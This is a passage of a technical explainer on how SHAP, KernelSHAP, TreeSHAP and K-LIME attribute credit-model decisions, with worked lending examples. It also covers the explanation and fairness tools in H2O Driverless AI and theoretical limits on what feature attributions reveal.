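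Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the observational and interventional versions a "catch-22". The observational version requires an estimate of how the other features vary with the known ones, for every possible set of known features, and its results depend on which features someone decides to include. The interventional version runs the model on combinations that can't occur. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, for example, filling it in independently produces cases unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminated against real people but behaved differently on such artificial cases, which made the explanations look fair. They conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance. Their argument succeeds on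 that point, but Shapley values can still show that a model uses a feature. An exact interventional attribution other than zero proves this, even if the model uses the feature only for combinations that never occur.

Other researchers have tried to settle the matter with causal knowledge. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the missing features according to what would happen to them if someone intervened to set the known ones. If belonging to the minority leads people to live in flagged postcodes, perhaps because of past housing discrimination, then setting G changes P, and G gets 0.083. If some third factor causes both, setting G does not change P, and G gets zero. The lender's data would look the same either way. An "asymmetric" variant, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If G is the cause, it would give 0.167 to G and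 nothing to the postcode, even though the formula contains the postcode and not G.

These answers may be better suited to a question about discrimination, but they require someone to justify causal assumptions that the data can't confirm. *cc-Shapley* (2026), one such attempt, likewise finds that its interventional quantities match ordinary data averages only in some cases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions as controversial. The terminology is also unsettled. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for filling in inputs according to the causal structure and calls filling them in independently a "random baseline". A SHAP report needs to state which calculation the software performed, because the name alone may not identify it.

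### KernelSHAP and the cost of an answer

Two features give four sets of known features to evaluate. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so 30 features give about 1.07 billion. If the software averages the model's output for each set over 100 background cases, calculating the exact SHAP values for one applicant would take more than 100 billion runs of the model.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model and evaluates only a sample of these sets. For each sampled set, it keeps the applicant's values for the known features, fills in the others from the background data, and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate to the averages, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. With M features, a set of size s has the weight

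(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set with one known feature has a weight of 0.1, and so does a set with nine, while a set with five has a weight of about 0.0014. Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP also gives high weight to copies that share almost nothing with the applicant, because they show what a feature does on its own. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, which forces the surrogate to match the average score and the applicant's score exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the sets reproduces the Shapley values.

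*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, confirms that KernelSHAP is interventional by default. When KernelSHAP fits its values to a sample of the feature sets, they are estimates, and the error can be large when there are many features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared KernelSHAP with near-exact values on four collections of texts, where every word is a feature. Typical errors ranged from 10% to 43% of the largest attribution in the text, compared with 16% to 84% for an older sampling method. Errors this large can change the order of the top features. They should be smaller for a loan model with 20 features than for a text with hundreds of words, but a lender that reports the "top four reasons" would still need to check that more samples don't change the list.

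KernelSHAP forces the attributions to add up to the correct total even when the individual attributions are wrong, so a correct sum is no evidence that the sample was large enough.

Several recent methods get more accuracy from the same number of model runs. One evaluates each sampled set of features together with the set of all the features it left out. Researchers had known for years that this pairing improved accuracy, but not why it did. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Shapley value depends on only one component of the game, and that pairing removes the irrelevant component from the regression. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, had state-of-the-art accuracy when allowed more runs. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between features to the surrogate and reports better estimates than KernelSHAP. Pelegrina and colleagues had earlier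 assumed that features interact only in pairs, which for 30 features reduces the number of unknowns from about a billion to 465. QuadraSHAP needs no sampling, but works only for games with a particular product structure.

According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), FastSHAP avoids solving a new optimisation problem for every case and can return values in real time. A loan officer could then see an explanation before the decision letter goes out. But none of these methods settles how to fill in missing features, so they may estimate the wrong quantity, even if they do it quickly and precisely.

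### TreeSHAP and its two versions

Many lenders use ensembles of decision trees, for which SHAP doesn't need to sample. A tree has a limited number of paths from its first question to its final scores, and TreeSHAP works through those paths instead of every set of features. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) distinguishes two common variants. Background SHAP fills in missing features from an explicit set of background cases. Path-dependent SHAP follows both branches at any question about a missing feature and weights each branch by the proportion of training cases that went that way, using counts the tree stored during training.

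Path-dependent SHAP is quicker and needs no background data, but its results depend on how the tree is built. Suppose half the lender's past applicants live in flagged postcodes, and 80% of those applicants have high debt, compared with 20% of the rest. The average score is 0.33, and the gap to explain is 0.27. One tree splits on postcode first and then debt, while another splits on debt first. Both give all four profiles exactly the scores in the lender's formula.

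| Method | High debt | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, using background data | 0.110 | 0.160 |
| Observational | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| Path-dependent, postcode asked first | 0.065 | 0.205 |
| Path-dependent, debt asked first | 0.170 | 0.100 |

The order of the questions decides which problem looks more important, even though it doesn't change any applicant's result. This happens because the counts on a branch reflect the answers given higher up but not those further down. Sundararajan and Najmi report Lundberg's clarification that the method assumes features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". A large ensemble contains trees with many different orders, which may reduce the effect without removing it. Kumar and colleagues class this variant as observational, but note that it can't give credit to features the trees never use, because the trees hold no information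 about them. The group label would therefore receive zero credit.

The practical argument for path-dependent SHAP has been that it takes less computation than background SHAP, but that advantage is shrinking. Background SHAP used to compare every applicant with every background case, so explaining 100,000 applicants against 10,000 cases meant a billion comparisons. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) groups the background cases by which of a path's conditions they meet and counts the cases in each group. The computation then grows with the number of applicants plus the number of background cases, 110,000 in this example, instead of with their product.

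These methods still had trouble with deep trees, because their preparatory step grew as 3 to the power of the depth. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to 2 to the power of the depth. At depth 15, the factor is 32,768 instead of about 14.3 million. The paper reports exact results for trees up to depth 21, and speed-ups over the best earlier method of 33 times at depth 12 and 162 times at depth 15. For trees of ordinary depth, a lender now has little reason to accept attributions that vary with the order of the questions.

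### Choosing the background data

Every interventional attribution is a comparison with the background cases, and somebody has to choose them. The same applicant, under the same formula, gets a different explanation from each of these choices:

| Background data | Average score | High debt | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have each problem, independently | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| The three profiles the lender accepts, equally common | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
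| One person with neither problem | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Only people in flagged postcodes, half with high debt | 0.45 | 0.150 | 0 |

The last row matters most for anyone trying to catch a harmful model. If a branch office serves only flagged areas and uses its own customers as background data, SHAP gives the postcode a value of zero in every explanation, because all the customers have flagged postcodes. The calculation is correct, but the model still uses the postcode, so a zero from SHAP, like one from LIME, is weak evidence that a feature is harmless.

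*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favors the average output as a reference point over the output for one chosen case, which "can be arbitrary". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows how an all-zero reference case can mislead, since zero may be a meaningless value for a feature or one of two codes for gender. Using the average case is odd in a different way, because a person of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both. For a refused loan applicant, accepted applicants are a sensible reference, since she probably wants to know how she differed from them. A lender can defend other choices, but a reader needs to know which reference the lender used to interpret the attributions.

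### What the applicant cannot read off the number

Removing the postcode flag would lower the applicant's score by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, and paying off her debt would lower it by 0.30. The attributions are only 0.175 for the flag and 0.125 for the debt. SHAP averages each factor's effect over people with and without the other, and she has both.

The mistake could lose her a loan. Suppose the lender's cut-off were 0.40. Subtracting each attribution separately from 0.60 leaves 0.475 and 0.425, both still above the cut-off, so she would conclude that fixing one problem couldn't help, when either change would get her the loan. Kumar and colleagues observe more generally that SHAP explains why a score differs from the average, while a person who wants a better result needs a comparison with that result.

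Even the sign of an attribution can mislead readers about how changing an input would affect the score. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model with one input computes 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages zero across the population. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and her input gets an attribution of +2. Although the attribution is positive, raising x would lower her score, as would reducing it, because 2 is the maximum.

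A SHAP value also doesn't measure what would happen if the applicant changed something in her life. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a program's inputs from the real characteristics they record, and their argument for the interventional version concerns only the inputs. The real characteristics affect one another. If she paid off her debt by emptying her savings account, a model that also used savings might give her a worse score. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance by whether intervening on a feature changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes this from association and predictive usefulness. By that definition, a postcode could have no causal relevance to repayment and still get a SHAP value of 0.175.

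## What H2O Driverless AI computes and reports

The company H2O.ai introduced Driverless AI in 2017. The software uses methods related to both LIME and SHAP. A user supplies a table of past cases and picks the column to predict, such as whether each borrower defaulted. According to the company's product page, *H2O Driverless AI*, the software then automatically charts the data, creates new features, chooses and tunes models, writes documentation, produces explanations, and exports code for scoring new cases.

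H2O.ai still develops Driverless AI. *Driverless AI prior releases* dates version 2.5 to August 2026, and that version's guide, *Using Driverless AI* (2026), has chapters on interpretability and automatic documentation. The fullest account of the individual explanations, *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, describes version 1.10, which H2O.ai stopped supporting in August 2025, so some defaults may have changed since. H2O.ai wrote all of these pages, so they are good evidence of what the software calculates but not of how well the calculations work.

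The product page advertises "a reason code for every single prediction". A reason code is a short stated reason for a prediction. K-LIME is the method designed to produce these codes, but in version 1.10 *Interpret a model* lists it among the "legacy explainers", which run only if the user switches them on.

### How K-LIME produces reason codes

LIME fits a new surrogate for each case, using altered copies of that case. K-LIME makes no copies. It sorts the real training cases into groups and fits one surrogate to each group. Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*, a booklet from the company, describe the steps:

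1. Sort the training cases into K clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts each case in the cluster whose average it is closest to.
2. Run the finished model on every case. In each cluster, fit a linear surrogate to the model's predictions, ignoring what actually happened to the people.
3. Try different values of K and keep the one that gives the highest R² between the surrogates' predictions and the model's.
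4. Fit one global surrogate to all the cases, and use it for any cluster with fewer than 20 members.
5. To explain a case, multiply each coefficient in its cluster's surrogate by the case's own value for that feature. The products are the reason code values, which the software also writes out as sentences.

This removes the random copies and the kernel width, and it avoids fitting the surrogate to impossible combinations of features. But everyone in a cluster shares the same coefficients, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a cluster boundary can get different reasons.

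The booklet's example is a credit-card customer whose probability of default is 0.740 according to the model and 0.817 according to the surrogate. The surrogate starts from an intercept of 0.418 and adds 0.251 because the customer's most recent payment is two months late. The next four reasons, all late payments in other months, add between 0.019 and 0.056 each. Hall and colleagues call the surrogate an acceptable approximation and consider its reason codes likely to be accurate. But its prediction differs from the model's by 0.077, more than any reason except the first adds. The first reason is therefore probably reliable, but the order of the others is doubtful.

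Multiplying a coefficient by a value also compares the customer with someone whose value is zero. In an invented example in the documentation, a credit score of 600 has a coefficient of 0.0005 and so adds 0.30 to the risk. Nobody has a credit score of zero. Compared with an average customer on 700, the same coefficient would give this customer −0.05. (The invented surrogate treats a higher credit score as riskier.)

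### The refused applicant in one cluster or two

Suppose the invented lender's four kinds of applicant are equally common and K-LIME puts them all in one cluster. Without a penalty on the coefficients, K-LIME then fits the same surrogate as LIME does when it weights all four profiles equally. The surrogate fits well overall, but the refused applicant's reason codes again explain a score of 0.55 instead of 0.60.

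K-LIME would find a better fit with two clusters. The split could follow either feature:

| Clusters | R² | Intercept | High debt | Flagged postcode | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Two, split by postcode | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Two, split by debt | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the clusters follow the postcode, the surrogate matches the model perfectly, but the applicant's reasons omit her postcode and list only that her debt was too high. Everyone in her cluster has a flagged postcode, so the flag cannot account for any difference between them, and its effect moves into the intercept. Real clusters rarely split so neatly, but a feature that varies little within a cluster can lose its reason code in the same way.

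Hall and colleagues warn that strongly correlated features can make the clusters less useful, and they tell users to check R² and the surrogate's prediction for the individual case. The postcode split would pass both checks. A validator could still catch the problem by comparing the cluster with the global surrogate, which gives the postcode 0.30. The booklet recommends comparing local and global explanations, but an applicant who receives only her own reason codes can't do this.

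### Shapley values for features the software created

Driverless AI often replaces the original columns with features it creates. One example in *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* combines a customer's bill, education, marital status and sex into a single number, estimated from the outcomes of past customers in the same group. For tree ensembles, the software calculates Shapley values for these engineered features using the SHAP functions in XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used programs for building such models.

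A single attribution for four facts is of little use to an applicant, so Driverless AI also reports attributions for the original columns. By default it uses what H2O.ai calls the "naive" method, which divides each engineered feature's Shapley value equally among the columns that went into it. If a feature made from age and income has a Shapley value of 5, age and income each get 2.5 from it.

Suppose the software replaces debt and postcode with one engineered feature, the past default rate of people with the same combination of the two. The model can still give all four kinds of applicant the same scores. The table compares the equal split with SHAP values calculated directly from debt and postcode, again assuming the four profiles are equally common.

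| High debt (D) | Flagged postcode (P) | Score | Direct: debt | Direct: postcode | Equal split: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.125 | +0.175 | +0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | −0.125 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | +0.075 | −0.175 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.075 | −0.125 | −0.10 |

The equal split is roughly right for the refused applicant. For someone with a flagged postcode but no high debt, it assigns the postcode zero, because the added risk from the flag and the reduction from low debt cancel out before the software divides the total. For someone with high debt outside the flagged area, it shows the debt as lowering her risk. The software does this calculation in log-odds when the outcome is yes or no, but the sign for her debt is wrong on that scale too.

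KernelSHAP, which works on the original columns, is also available but is off by default in version 1.10. Another default setting speeds up the Shapley calculation by approximating the model's predictions. The attributions may then not add up to the actual prediction, which would remove one of SHAP's main advantages over LIME.

### Trees, curves and missing features

A surrogate decision tree imitates the whole model as a flow chart. In the booklet's credit-card example, it shows the highest risk for customers who were late with two particular bills and paid less than 16,520 in another month. H2O.ai acknowledges that there are "few guarantees" that the tree represents the model accurately, and the software displays the tree's typical error.

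A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature changes and the others keep their recorded values. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot does the same for one person. In the loan example, the average score rises from 0.20 without high debt to 0.40 with it, and from 0.15 outside the flagged postcodes to 0.45 inside them. Neither average reaches the cut-off of 0.50, although the lender refuses a quarter of its applicants. The refused applicant's ICE plots show how far her score would fall without the debt or without the postcode flag, but her SHAP values don't show this. According to the *Change Log*, H2O.ai added partial dependence plots for pairs of features in January 2024, which make interactions like the one between debt and postcode easier to see.

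Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, measures how a prediction changes when a feature is missing. For a yes/no outcome, Driverless AI usually estimates this with a random forest trained to imitate the model. *General Considerations* notes that LOCO, unlike K-LIME, accounts for interactions, but that the two can roughly agree.

K-LIME and LOCO disagree in the documentation's invented example. When LOCO removes the customer's debt-to-income ratio, the predicted risk rises from 0.85 to 0.99, which implies that the ratio was lowering it. K-LIME attributes an increase of 0.30 to the same ratio. The software then removes the signs from the LOCO values and rescales them so that the largest is 1, so the chart does not show this disagreement.

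### Settings that change the model

None of these explanations change the model, but other settings affect how the software builds it. The user sets dials for accuracy, time and interpretability, and can require the model to be monotonic, meaning that its score can move in only one direction as a feature increases. For example, a monotonic lending model could not give an applicant a better score for missing one more payment.

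*Monotonicity Constraints* explains that the software chooses the direction of each constraint from the data. By default, it constrains the model to follow a feature's correlation with the outcome if that correlation is stronger than 0.1, whether positive or negative. One recipe builds an entire tree ensemble with these constraints. A stricter recipe, called "compliant", uses only a generalized linear model, with no ensemble and no interactions between features, according to an older edition of *Expert Settings*. The newer *Training Settings* still lists both recipes.

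Neither setting would have helped the refused applicant. The lender's formula is already monotonic, since each problem raises the risk score. If people in flagged postcodes defaulted more often in the past, the constraint would prevent the flag from ever lowering anyone's risk score. Without the interaction, a logistic regression fitted to the four default rates would put her risk of default at about 0.58, and the lender would still refuse her. These settings make it easier for a validator to see how the postcode affects the score, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the model.

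Hall and colleagues advise users who find an explanation unreasonable to remove the problematic features and retrain, or to change the settings. In this example, a model retrained on debt alone would give 0.40 to everyone with high debt and 0.20 to everyone else, so the applicant would get her loan. But if the original scores were accurate, 60 in every 100 applicants like her would default, and the lender would bear the losses.

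### Tests that can stop a release

Sensitivity analysis lets the user change a column and score the cases again. In *Task 6*, part of an H2O.ai tutorial on predicting loan amounts, raising every applicant's income by 25% changes the prediction by 11.78%. The same tool can test a sensitive feature such as sex. H2O.ai treats a minimal change in the predictions as an indication of fairness, but a model that passes this test can still discriminate. The invented lender refuses only minority applicants, yet changing the ethnic-minority label would leave every score the same.

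Disparate impact analysis can find this problem because it compares results for whole groups. The user chooses a variable, such as sex or ethnicity, and a reference group. For approvals, the main figure is

adverse impact ratio = protected group's approval rate ÷ reference group's approval rate

If a lender approves 30% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning, so this lender fails. It would need to approve 40% of minority applicants to reach the threshold. Driverless AI also flags ratios above 1.25, which identifies the same gap when the user picks the other group as the reference.

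The result can depend on which outcome the user counts. Suppose a lender approves 90% of one group and 96% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which passes easily, but the ratio of refusal rates (10% to 4%) is 2.5, which fails badly. Users can easily confuse the two outcomes when a model predicts default, because its "positive" prediction leads to a refusal.

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, trace the four-fifths rule to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and show that a model can pass it and still have another disparity. In their credit-card example, women's adverse impact ratio was 0.887, above the 0.8 threshold. But among the people the model expected to repay, women's default rate was 0.787 times men's. They conclude that men may have been receiving credit they could not repay, possibly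 at women's expense. They suggest a small change to the cut-off, and add that US compliance and litigation often do not apply the four-fifths threshold to measures other than the adverse impact ratio.

Group averages can also hide unfair treatment of particular people. H2O.ai warns that the test may miss this "local discrimination", especially in complex, unconstrained models, and recommends using the test with constrained models.

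A model that fails a fairness test can still be deployed unchanged, as the tutorial shows. The user compares the sexes with women as the reference group, and the software marks men as treated unfairly and women as treated fairly. The result for women is uninformative because the test compares the reference group with itself. The result for men doesn't establish that they are worse off, because the software flags ratios that are too high as well as too low. The tutorial concludes that the model is not fair across both groups, then moves on to the next chart and, in the following task, to deployment, without a step for finding or fixing the cause. Because it was written to teach the controls, the tutorial is weak evidence of what banks do.

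### Warnings from the product's own researchers

Hall and Gill, who helped write the booklet, still worked at H2O.ai when they published the guidelines with Schmidt. They warned that explanations can become a "faulty safeguard" for harmful models, a phrase Hall had already used in his 2018 advice to practitioners. Their four guidelines ask practitioners to:

- use explanations to understand a model, and not as sufficient grounds for trusting it;
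- learn how people can misuse explanations, including to cover for an abusive model or to steal private data;
- check surrogate models against explanations calculated directly from the original model;
- use highly interpretable models for decisions that can change someone's life.

To illustrate the first guideline, they trained an unconstrained tree ensemble on the credit-card data that the booklet also uses. SHAP values showed that the model relied heavily on the customer's most recent repayment status, but only comparing its predictions with real outcomes showed that it relied on this too heavily. It often failed to predict defaults by customers whose recent payments were on time and recoveries by customers whose recent payments were late.

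Different explanatory methods found the same important features, which the booklet presents as somewhat reassuring. This agreement makes it more likely that the model uses those features, but it can't establish that the model uses them well.

Hall, Gill and Schmidt write that "Explanation is Not a Frontline Fairness Tool". They recommend using disparate impact tests to find unfair patterns, and using explanations to help understand those patterns. For example, a lender could average the SHAP values separately for each group to find which features most reduce one group's chances of getting a loan. For the invented lender, this would identify the postcode.

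Driverless AI has tools for following most of this advice, but its defaults don't enforce it. According to the booklet, the software by default trains models that are neither linear nor monotonic. For such a model, the version 1.10 defaults would give a lender equal-split attributions and a fairness test that H2O.ai considers better suited to constrained models.

No published independent evaluation appears to test whether the product's explanations are faithful or help anyone prevent harm. H2O.ai says Commonwealth Bank of Australia used its predictive models to cut customers' scam losses by 76% from their 2022 peak. Even if the models caused the whole reduction, that would be evidence that their predictions helped, not the explanations. Research on LIME and SHAP is relevant to the product, but it doesn't directly test K-LIME's clusters or the equal split.

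## Mathematical proofs of what an explanation can reveal about a model

A model can use a feature even if that feature's SHAP value is zero. Three groups of researchers have proved more general results about what a reader can infer from attributions. All three groups assume that the software calculates the values exactly, so larger samples and faster algorithms would not remove the problems they found.

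### When an attribution is no better than a coin toss

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution shows how a model behaves near one case, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's risk score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the correct total, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its term were the whole model.

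The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take many values, and some background cases lie outside the range the user is asking about.
- The set of models the lender might be using is moderately rich. Whatever the behaviour near the applicant, the set includes models that behave that way there and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

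Suppose a lender's model has a separate term for income. An applicant earns 50,000, while half the background cases earn 30,000 and half earn 70,000. The SHAP value for income is the term at 50,000 minus its average at the other two incomes. Here are four possible versions of the term, with straight lines between the points:

| Model | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | SHAP value for income |
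|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Income has a SHAP value of zero in models A, B and C, yet a small rise in the applicant's income would leave her predicted risk unchanged under A, lower it under B and raise it under C. Model D predicts the same risk for her as model A at every income from 40,000 to 60,000, but their SHAP values differ. The attribution depends on how the model treats the background cases, who may be very different from her. The proof generalises these examples by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen attribution.

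Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model does not respond to income near the applicant, and the alternative that it responds as B does. The user looks at the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, across all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, across all the models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that

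specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which add up to 1. No user can achieve a higher sum, because a user who sees a zero rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability q for models A and B. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − q and sensitivity at most q.

The same limit applies when a user wants to know which way to move a feature, or whether a model relies on something spurious, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival measure. Their theorem challenges the general inference from a zero value to no effect, though it doesn't show that the study's conclusion was false.

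The theorem is less of a problem for a validator who only wants to know whether a model uses a feature at all. Model D's value of −0.10 is misleading about this applicant, but it correctly shows that the model uses income somewhere. Driverless AI can make the model monotonic, but that would make the attribution little more informative about her. It would rule out C but not A or B, and the user would already know from the constraint which direction to expect.

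A guarantee that covers every possible model is a demanding standard, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, and for certain background data, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, which is poor but still better than random guessing.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested whether attributions predicted the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, LIME and the gradient (the slope of the model's output at the case) sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to guessing. So the problem also occurs in models that were not designed for a proof. The experiments did not include the tree ensembles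 that many lenders use.

### Asking the model directly

Running the model at incomes of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 is enough to tell A, B and C apart. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to find that out.

To find out whether a feature matters near a case, for example, the user can pick n random values within a distance δ, run the model on each and see whether the output changes. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε. This test then has

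specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a sensitivity of 92% after five runs. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features the user varies together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90%. By comparison, a SHAP explanation in their experiments used 500 sets of features and 100 background cases, which could mean 50,000 runs.

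The guarantee fails if the output can jump, as it can in a decision tree, because random values may miss a narrow jump. Yes/no features are easier because a single run with the feature flipped is enough. Driverless AI's sensitivity analysis and ICE plots make queries of this kind.

Direct queries need access to the model, which a refused applicant rarely has. A validator who has access still won't discover the postcode's effect without thinking to vary it, whereas SHAP lists every feature. It therefore makes sense to use attributions to find suspicious features and direct queries to check them, as long as nobody skips a feature just because its attribution is zero.

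### How much an explanation rules out

A refused applicant who can't query the model has only her score and her explanation. The score alone rules out every model that would have given her a different one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* how much more the explanation rules out. They start with F, the set of models the lender might be using, given what the applicant already knows. F_predict contains the models in F that give her this score, and F_explain contains the models in F_predict that also give her this explanation.

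They measure the richness of each set by its Rademacher complexity, which is its ability to fit random noise. Draw n cases at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match over all draws and tosses:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of case xᵢ. If outputs run from −1 to 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1. A set with a single model has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches average out. With two cases, a set of two models, one that gives every case +1 and one that gives every case −1, has a complexity of 0.5. Half the time the two random labels agree, so one of the models matches both and scores 1. Otherwise both models score 0.

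An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

By this definition, the refused applicant's explanation is informative if she already knows that the model uses only debt and postcode, and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Her score of 0.60 and her SHAP values of 0.125 and 0.175 leave only one number, a, undetermined:

| Applicant | Score | If a = 0.20 | If a = 0 |
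|---|---|---|---|
| High debt only | a | 0.20 | 0 |
| Flagged postcode only | a + 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 − 2a | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The first set of scores comes from the lender's real formula. The second comes from a bizarre model that assigns much higher risk to people with neither problem than to people with one. The explanation for her is exactly the same under both models.

She is worse off if she knows only that the model is a decision tree of any depth and the features are continuous, such as income. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is then uninformative for every applicant and every n. The interventional values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for profiles that share at least one exact value with the applicant, and nobody drawn at random has exactly her income. A deep enough tree can put each of the n people in a tiny leaf of their own,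 give them outputs that match the coin tosses, and still produce the same explanation for her. The explanation is therefore compatible with almost any treatment of other applicants.

The same holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, even though SHAP recovers each tree's exact contribution to the applicant's score. The interventional version of SHAP has a known weakness, which is that it uses impossible combinations of features, and this can also make it uninformative. Günther and colleagues show this with two features that always have equal values.

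If the applicant knows that the tree has at most K levels of questions, SHAP becomes informative once n is large enough. She can subtract all the attributions from her score to get the model's average output. A tree with K levels has at most 2ᴷ leaves, or eight if K is 3. Fitting some random labels takes every leaf, so the tree cannot also be adjusted to give that average, and she can rule those labels out.

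However, "informative" is a weak standard, because an explanation meets it by reducing the complexity even slightly. The proof for shallow trees uses only the average output, which gives no information about postcodes. A validator should give more weight to the negative result, where the explanation fails to meet even this standard, than to the positive one.

The analysis suggests two remedies. The lender could disclose how simple its model is, for example by stating the maximum depth of its trees. Or it could certify that the explanation holds for a neighbourhood, by publishing a radius r and a number δ such that the explanations of any two cases within r of the applicant differ by at most δ times the distance between those cases. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradient explanations informative for models with limited slopes, but they do not prove it for SHAP.

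Anchors explain a decision with a rule, such as "applicants with debts above 10,000 and incomes below 20,000 are refused". A rule without exceptions can be informative, but a rule with any exceptions is uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. This is another reason to prefer guarantees that hold throughout a region. The applicant can't verify such guarantees, so someone with access to the model would have to.

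### Exact scores in the wrong order

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues needs features with many possible values, but yes/no features have problems of their own. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare exact Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features S is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees her prediction, whatever the other features are:

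for every case x: if x matches the applicant on S, then f(x) = f(applicant)

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant. By this definition, exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use an example with only two features, which is easy to turn into a lending model. Suppose a lender gives every self-employed applicant a risk score of 0.60. Employees score 0.75 in flagged postcodes and 0.15 elsewhere, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common. For a self-employed applicant in a flagged postcode, self-employment alone guarantees the 0.60, so her postcode is irrelevant. The average score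 is 0.525, and SHAP divides the gap of 0.075 as follows:

| Order of arrival | Self-employment adds | Flagged postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment first | +0.075 | 0 |
| Postcode first | −0.075 | +0.150 |
| SHAP value | 0 | +0.075 |

The feature that determines her score gets a value of zero, while all of the attribution goes to a feature that has no effect on it. In the original example, the two values are 0 and 0.25. Switching between the interventional and observational versions would not help, because they give the same values when the features are independent, as they are here.

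This explanation would mislead the applicant, who might think that moving house would lower her score. It could still help a validator. The flag raises an employee's score from 0.15 to 0.75, which is a real problem, and an explanation that draws attention to postcodes points to it indirectly.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases also exist for any even number of yes/no features from four upwards. One of its constructions uses a switch that chooses between two copies of the same function, each with its own features. When the two copies have matching values, whatever the switch adds in one order of arrival cancels out in a mirror-image order, so the switch gets a score of zero even though it is relevant. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score, ignoring signs.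 Létoffé and colleagues give examples with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs in response to the objection that yes/no models are artificial.

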